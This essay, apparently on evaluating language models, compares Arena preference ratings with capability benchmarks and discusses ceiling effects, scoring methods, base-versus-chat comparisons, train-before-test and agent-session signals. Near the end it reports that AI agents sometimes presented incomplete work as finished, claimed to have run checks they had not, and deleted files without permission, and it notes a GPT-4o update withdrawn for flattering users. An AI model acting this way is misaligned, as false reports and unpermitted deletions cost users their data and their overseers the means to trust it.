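Agreement is strong in the first group, which has the widest range of ECI scores (146.5 to 161.0), but weak in the lower two. The weak agreement therefore comes from models having similar scores rather than from their high rank. Three models in the first group were in Arena's top ten: Claude Fable 5 (ECI 161.0), Claude Opus 4.7 (156.3) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6). Their Arena ratings were only three points apart.

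The index is uncertain too. Epoch's interval for GPT-5 runs from 147.3 to 156.3, which includes the scores of many of its rivals. Some of the weak agreement within groups must come from errors in the index rather than from the voters.

### GPT-5 below GPT-4o

Some disagreements are too large for that explanation. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 101st for text and GPT-5 (High) 113th, although GPT-5's ECI score is 150.0 and GPT-4o's is 129.3. That 20.7-point gap is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which has the highest ECI score of the 33 models.

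Epoch tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Arena tested a different one, but four months of updates are unlikely to have closed a 21-point gap. GPT-5's effort setting doesn't explain the result either, because Arena's entry was already set to high.

The ranks exaggerate the disagreement because ratings are close together in this part of the table. The models ranked 131st and 173rd are only about 25 points apart, so a gap of twelve places is probably less than 10 points. Voters therefore treated GPT-5 and GPT-4o as roughly equal, although their test results differ widely. Ranks can also change when the models themselves have not. Four days earlier, Arena ranked GPT-5 108th and GPT-4o 95th, and it then added five models to the table.

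This may be partly because Arena's GPT-4o was the version tuned for ChatGPT, as it stood a month before OpenAI released an update that it later withdrew for flattering users. But tuning for conversation isn't enough to please voters, because GPT-5 Chat ranked 126th, below GPT-5 (High). OpenAI's later models didn't rise steadily either. GPT-5.1 (High) ranked 79th and GPT-5.2 (High) ranked 108th, although GPT-5.2's ECI score was about 4 points higher.

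### Claude Opus 5.5 level with Claude Fable 5.2

Votes and other measures can also give very different comparisons of two current models from the same developer. In the November text table, Claude Opus 5.5 was five points above Claude Fable 5.2, so it would be expected to win 50.7% of their battles. That same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of about 21% for Opus and 41.3% for Fable on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's.

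The table adds the models' results on two other Arena leaderboards, taken from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The agent score draws on users' behaviour as well as their votes. Effort settings are in brackets.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 1,507 (high) | 1,502 (max) |
| Arena, web development | 1,819 (max) | 1,824 (extra high) |
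| Arena, agents | 19.1% (max) | 27.4% (max) |
| Remote Labor Index | about 21% | 41.3% (high) |

Fable had the higher effort setting in the text table, so low effort can't explain why it didn't lead there. Some pairs of instruct and reasoning models suggest that more effort can occasionally reduce a model's votes, but that effect would have to be large to cancel out an advantage like the one on the Remote Labor Index.

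Chance can't explain it either. According to IT之家, the 95% interval is about 6 points either way for Opus and 9 for Fable, so the margin on the difference between them is about 11 points. Opus's true win rate against Fable is probably between 49% and 52%, and more votes would only confirm that voters find it hard to choose between them.

The two models differ more on longer tasks. Fable is clearly ahead on both Arena's agent score and the Remote Labor Index, which involve multi-step work. People also judge the results on the Remote Labor Index, so the difference isn't simply between human opinion and automatic tests. Those judges inspect a finished project, while text voters compare two replies to a message.

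### GPT-6 Astra in mathematics, web development and chat

GPT-6 Astra has the most uneven record of the three cases. In the week to 6 September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) showed it first in web development, with a rating of 1,797 based on only 1,199 votes. By 22 November it had 9,391 votes and had fallen to seventh with a rating of 1,764, still a strong result.

According to Arena's changelog, Astra joined the text leaderboard on 11 September, running at maximum effort. In November it was outside the top 15, so its rating was at most 1,493 and its expected score against the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was at most 45%.

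OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on the current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. Astra also helped to prove a new result, published by OpenAI, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. Mathematicians had recently proved this for a gap of 240. Even so, Astra ranked below Fable 5, which was sixth, in the November text table.

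OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, and Arena's entry used the maximum effort setting, so the comparison is reasonably fair with respect to effort.

Astra's presentation may help explain its text rank. In a test by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, models were given simulated office projects that would take several weeks. Astra's analysis was rated well above that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its presentation was rated lower. Chat voters notice presentation immediately and often can't assess the analysis. This explanation is tentative, though, because the projects were very different from chat.

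Capability tests also give conflicting results for Astra. In Anthropic's results, it scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, the same as Opus 5.5 and half of Fable 5.2's score. In OpenAI's own comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on one version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis announced in September that the two were tied at 53. Astra's low text rank is surprising given its performance in mathematics, but there is no agreed order of overall capability to check the voters' ranking against.

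### How everyday prompts hide differences

If nearly every model can answer a question well, the question can't be used to tell which model is best. A short calculation shows how strong this ceiling effect can be. Suppose A and B are equally good at everyday questions, but A is so much better at hard ones that a voter who could check both answers would choose A's 90% of the time. Each row of the table adds one condition to the row above.

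| Condition | A's expected score | A's rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| All questions are hard, and voters can check the answers | 90% | 382 |
| Only 10% of questions are hard | 54% | 28 |
| Voters have to guess on half of the hard questions | 52% | 14 |
| B's manner wins 53% of the everyday votes | 49.3% | −5 |

A's very large advantage on hard questions shrinks to 14 points, so a slight preference for B's manner is enough to put A behind. This can happen even if every voter is careful, because few people can check a research-level proof and few visitors ask for one.

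Some evidence suggests that everyday prompts work this way. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that hadn't changed. Voters called both answers bad 17% of the time, so they evidently found at least one answer good enough in most battles.

Voters became harder to please between 2023 and 2024. Fourteen pairs of models met often in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Stricter voters don't seem to have been any better at telling the same two models apart, so rising standards alone probably won't remove the ceiling.

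Exams also separate models poorly when scores are near the maximum. OpenAI's comparison includes Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model that was 11th in the text table, ahead of Astra. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Astra scored 96.0% and Flash 95.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks through the command line, Astra scored 57.9% and Flash 19.1%. Someone who looked only at GPQA would think the two models nearly equal, as might someone who looked only at the text table.

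Ratings and tests can also disagree because they cover different kinds of request, even when the test is sound. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with votes from a Basque arena. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes, but average scores on English and Spanish benchmarks had no significant correlation with them. The one English test that did correlate with the votes included questions about Basque culture, which users probably also asked about.

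### Hard prompts, expert prompts and web development

If easy questions hide differences, harder ones should reveal them. Arena's finding that Expert prompts separate models more sharply than Hard ones supports this.

Style still influences ratings on hard prompts, however. In Li and colleagues' 2024 figures, GPT-4o mini ranked higher on hard prompts than overall until they corrected for length and formatting.

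Nor does every technical category spread out the leaders. For software and IT prompts in November 2026, Arena had Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,549 and the next model at 1,548, a smaller gap than the seven points between the top two overall. The gap between first and tenth place, calculated from IT之家's tables, gives a better idea of the spread:

| Leaderboard | Week | First | Tenth | Gap | First's expected score against tenth |
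|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 September | 1,507 | 1,492 | 15 | 52% |
| Coding | 6 September | 1,552 | 1,533 | 19 | 53% |
| Web development | 6 September | 1,797 | 1,625 | 172 | 73% |
| Text | 22 November | 1,527 | 1,501 | 26 | 54% |
| Web development | 22 November | 1,824 | 1,743 | 81 | 61% |

The gap was barely wider on coding prompts but much wider in web development. Web development demands more of the model. It also lets the voter try out the page each model builds, and a broken button is much easier to notice than a mistake in a long explanation.

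A wider gap shows that the top text models may not be equally capable even though their ratings are close. It doesn't guarantee a better match with capability tests, because voters could be consistently choosing the more attractive page. Expert prompts should help in a similar way when the person asking knows the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer, but they help less when someone copies a difficult question from elsewhere.

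### Best at everyday chat

Arena can fairly reply that its text table was never meant to identify the best mathematician, since the page's heading is "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" For that purpose, a ceiling in the ratings is useful information. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are nearly tied, but their median costs per task in Arena's table are $0.08 and $0.24. Someone who wants help with ordinary messages can infer that the cheaper model will probably do just as well, whereas they would have chosen the expensive one based on the Remote Labor Index.

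The defence is weaker when a company or news report treats the same table as a ranking of intelligence. IT之家 guards against this by noting that the ratings reflect users' preferences rather than tests of ability.

A 200-point gap between two chat models is decent evidence that the higher-rated one is more capable, especially if the models are from different years. A gap of 5 or 10 points shows very little beyond people's chat preferences, even if thousands more votes make it statistically significant. A low text rank isn't a good reason to rule a model out for specialised work. A mathematician who chose from the top of the November text table would have passed over GPT-6 Astra.

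## How can models from different stages be compared fairly?

A base model and the chat model made from it are hard to compare because they need different prompts. A base model usually does best when its prompt includes solved examples, while a chat model needs the template its developer used in post-training. Using one format for both puts one model at a disadvantage. The choice of scoring method can also favor one model over the other.

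### Prompts that favour one stage

A prompt that contains only the request favours the chat model over the base model. In OpenAI's comparisons, adding solved examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced InstructGPT's lead from the equivalent of about 300 Arena points to about 155.

Other formats favour the base model. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 base and instruction-tuned models on NQ-Open, a test of short factual questions, with no solved examples in the prompt. They then trained every model on the same practice questions and ranked the models again. The ranks below are approximate because the researchers let models with statistically indistinguishable scores change places.

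| Model | Base, as released | Instruct, as released | Base, after training | Instruct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 56 | 44 | 37 | 41 |

Qwen2.5's instruct version initially ranked 22 places below its base, but ranked next to it after practice on other questions. That practice can't have supplied many of the answers, so the instruct version probably had the information already and lost marks for giving it in the wrong form. Format hardly affected Llama, though, and the smallest Qwen model's instruct version started above its base, so adding a fixed number of points to every chat model's score can't correct for format.

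### Probabilities or written answers

Researchers can score a model on a multiple-choice exam in several ways. In cloze scoring, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each option. They can also label the options with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters, or have the model write an answer and check it with a program.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared the first two methods on 56 base models. It tested whether models trained after November 2023 beat older ones pretrained with the same amount of compute. With lettered options, the newer models led by 6.8 points on MMLU, 12.0 on ARC Challenge (school science questions) and 11.4 on HellaSwag. With cloze scoring, the gap was at most 1.2 points on all three tests and was not statistically significant. The newer models'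 lead therefore seems to come from handling lettered questions better rather than from greater knowledge.

Scoring written answers can also change the order in which models rank. Zhang and colleagues compared models on two mathematics tests, scoring MathQA from probabilities and GSM8K from the answers the models wrote out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.55, so the tests put roughly 22% of pairs in opposite orders. The questions differed as well as the scoring, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. That would require scoring the same questions both ways.

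Both methods favor some stages over others. Scoring the first letter of the answer prevents a reasoning model from working through the problem, while a base model can lose points on a written test for rambling after a correct answer.

### The text-davinci-002 mistake

If behaviour depends this much on the prompt and the measure, inferring a model's training from its behaviour is risky. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described the oddly narrow output of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, for example, the model strongly favoured 97. The post's original title attributed this narrowness to RLHF.

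A side note in OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement said that the versions customers could use were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. The announcement also called RLHF the core technique for training the InstructGPT models, so it was natural to assume that text-davinci-002, one of those models, was trained with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalled discussing the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months without anyone correcting the mistake.

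OpenAI then published an index of its models, which showed that it had trained text-davinci-002 by SFT on human-written answers and on model answers that labellers rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the next model, text-davinci-003, as the true RLHF model.

This didn't rule out RLHF as a cause. According to a comment on janus's update, OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have acquired their narrowness through SFT.

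*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* tested the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, and found that it did not share the bias toward 97. Across four prompts, the base model's output wasn't consistently more varied than the two tuned models' output. The test initially used the wrong base model, davinci, and was corrected after readers pointed out that both tuned models came from code-davinci-002.

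The test measured the entropy of the next token, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. One commenter objected that this measure can miss repetition in longer texts. A model might have many ways to word each sentence of a story and still end every story with a wedding. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's. The researchers had also tried using embeddings to compare whole answers, but gave up because the method placed similar answers far apart.

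Narrow output is poor evidence of RLHF because other training can also produce it. If 90% of RLHF models and 70% of SFT models produced narrow output, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 56% confident that a model with narrow output had been through RLHF. The developer's training records are much better evidence. Without them, an outsider can safely say only that the model is "post-trained".

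### Giving every model the same training first

Even a correctly labelled base model may have been trained in ways that help it on a test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, meaning that developers use what they know about a test's format or subject without training on its questions. For example, Qwen 1.5's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and Llama 3's developers chose their pretraining mixture partly by checking benchmark scores. The researchers don't consider this cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

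They modelled a test score $A$ as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $C$ is the computing used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The fitted value of $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing.

To equalise preparation, the researchers trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. They did the same with 36 instruct and chat models. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

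| Models | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Instruct and chat | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

They also reproduced the gap on purpose by training only some copies of the older models, which put those copies ahead by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving all the copies further training reduced both leads to 0.6 points.

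There is strong evidence that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from practice with the format, because cloze scoring removes the lead without any training. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems can teach both mathematics and the format, so the older models may have caught up by learning mathematics the newer ones already knew. The adjustment also reduced the lead less on harder tests, from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems, perhaps because the practice material was less similar to those tests.

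Zhang and colleagues applied the idea, which they call train-before-test, to 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from a τ of 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of model pairs that two typical benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%.

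An invented example shows why this can happen. Three models differ in general ability and in how much practice they have had for two tests. Each score is the model's ability plus the benefit of practice.

| Model | Ability | Practice, test 1 | Practice, test 2 | Score, test 1 | Score, test 2 | Either test, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| B | 55 | 10 | 0 | 65 | 55 | 75 |
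| C | 50 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 60 | 70 |

At first, test 1 ranks the models B, A, C, and test 2 ranks them A, C, B. If enough training raises the benefit of practice to 20 points for every model, they differ only in ability, and both tests rank them A, B, C.

Real models fit this picture fairly well. After the training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before. But the researchers had excluded six benchmarks for odd results during training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The 86% figure therefore applies to benchmarks on which this kind of training works.

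Giving models the same fine-tuning before a test measures their potential, so someone who will use a model as it is still needs its score from before that fine-tuning. In a comparison of training stages, the shared fine-tuning can remove the difference being studied. For example, it removed most of the gap on the test between the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 and their base models. The method also doesn't measure tone, variety or calibration before the fine-tuning, and outsiders can't apply it to a model whose developer doesn't allow fine-tuning.

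Skill at predicting text isn't a good substitute either. How well a model predicted new web text before the extra training was a good guide to its benchmark rank afterwards for base models (τ of 0.78), but a much worse one for instruction-tuned models (0.51), because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### A design for a same-base study

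Olmo 3 would suit a careful study because its checkpoints are public. A researcher could take the base model and the Think versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and use those same four checkpoints throughout.

Next, the researcher looks for a good prompt for each checkpoint by trying 20 formats on 200 practice problems. The base model's formats contain solved examples, and the others use the chat template, with and without examples. Every checkpoint gets the same number of tries because a longer search would probably find a better prompt. The researcher then uses each checkpoint's best format, unchanged, on new problems, so that a lucky practice result doesn't count towards the final score.

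To compare capability, the researcher has each checkpoint answer 1,000 new problems that a program can check, and samples several answers per problem to measure both accuracy and pass@k. The researcher scores any multiple-choice problems from the probabilities the model assigns to the options, and reports those results separately.

The four checkpoints answer the same problems, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose DPO fixes 100 problems that the SFT model got wrong and breaks 60 that it got right, for a gain of 4 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is

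$$\frac{\sqrt{100+60-40^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

so the 95% interval is about 1.5 to 6.5. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54% and the researcher treated the two scores as unrelated samples, the margin would be 4.4 points either way, and the gain could be due to chance.

To measure preference, people compare unlabelled final answers to 500 everyday requests, with the reasoning hidden and the sides chosen at random. Four people judge each pair of answers. In the first round, answer length is not controlled. In the second, the researcher draws eight answers per checkpoint and shows the two, one from each checkpoint, that are closest in length. Comparing all six pairs of checkpoints in both rounds takes 24,000 judgements.

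Matching lengths directly doesn't rely on patterns in old votes, as style control does, but it can compare answers that are unusual for the models. If one model usually writes 100 words and another 400, a matched pair at 200 words contains an unusually long answer from the first and an unusually short one from the second. The results should include both rounds, because the first round shows which model people prefer when each behaves normally, and the second shows whether that preference holds when lengths are equal.

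Four votes on the same pair of answers are less informative than four votes on different pairs. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 votes on each pair of checkpoints carry about as much information as $2{,}000/(1+3\times0.3)$, or 1,050, independent votes. The margin of error on a 50% win rate is then 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if all 2,000 votes were independent.

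None of these margins covers random variation between training runs. Repeating DPO with a different random seed might produce a better or worse model, so a claim about DPO in general would need several runs, preferably on more than one base model.

### Signals from agent sessions

Votes and exams both miss a good deal of what happens when a model does a long job. Arena addresses part of this with its agent leaderboard, which randomly assigns a model to each session instead of asking users to compare two answers. For each signal, such as whether the user marks a task as successful, it estimates a model's effect. In simplified form, this is

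$$\Delta_m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bar{Y}_j$$

where $\bar{Y}_m$ is the average result in model $m$'s sessions and $M$ is the number of models. If users confirm success in 60% of a model's sessions and the average across models is 50%, its effect is 10 points. A score of 27% on this scale therefore doesn't mean that the model completes 27% of its jobs. Random assignment matters because users might otherwise save their hardest jobs for the models they trust most.

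At its launch, the leaderboard averaged five signals. Three came from users: confirmed success, the balance of praise and complaints, and whether the model acted on corrections. The other two came from the computer the agent was working on, and measured how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it called tools that don't exist. A user's liking for confident replies doesn't change whether a command fails, so style affects these two signals less.

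Such signals can still be badly designed. Arena's recovery signal used only sessions in which a command had failed, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. On 12 October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, using a language model to judge what counts as a failure. The index that Arena introduced in November combines task completion, praise relative to complaints, steerability and command reliability. How much weight each deserves is a matter of judgement, as with any combined score.

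User signals also share some of the weaknesses of votes. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, and a user who believes them may well mark the task as a success. Arena checks for such failures separately in its Alignment Index, using records of agents' actions. Across 90,000 sessions with 27 models, it found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

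Arena has used these signals to compare finished models, but not training stages. The same random assignment would work for the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of one model, and could show whether a stage that wins more votes also helps users finish more work. The base model would be harder to include because it would need a prompt that gets it to call tools.
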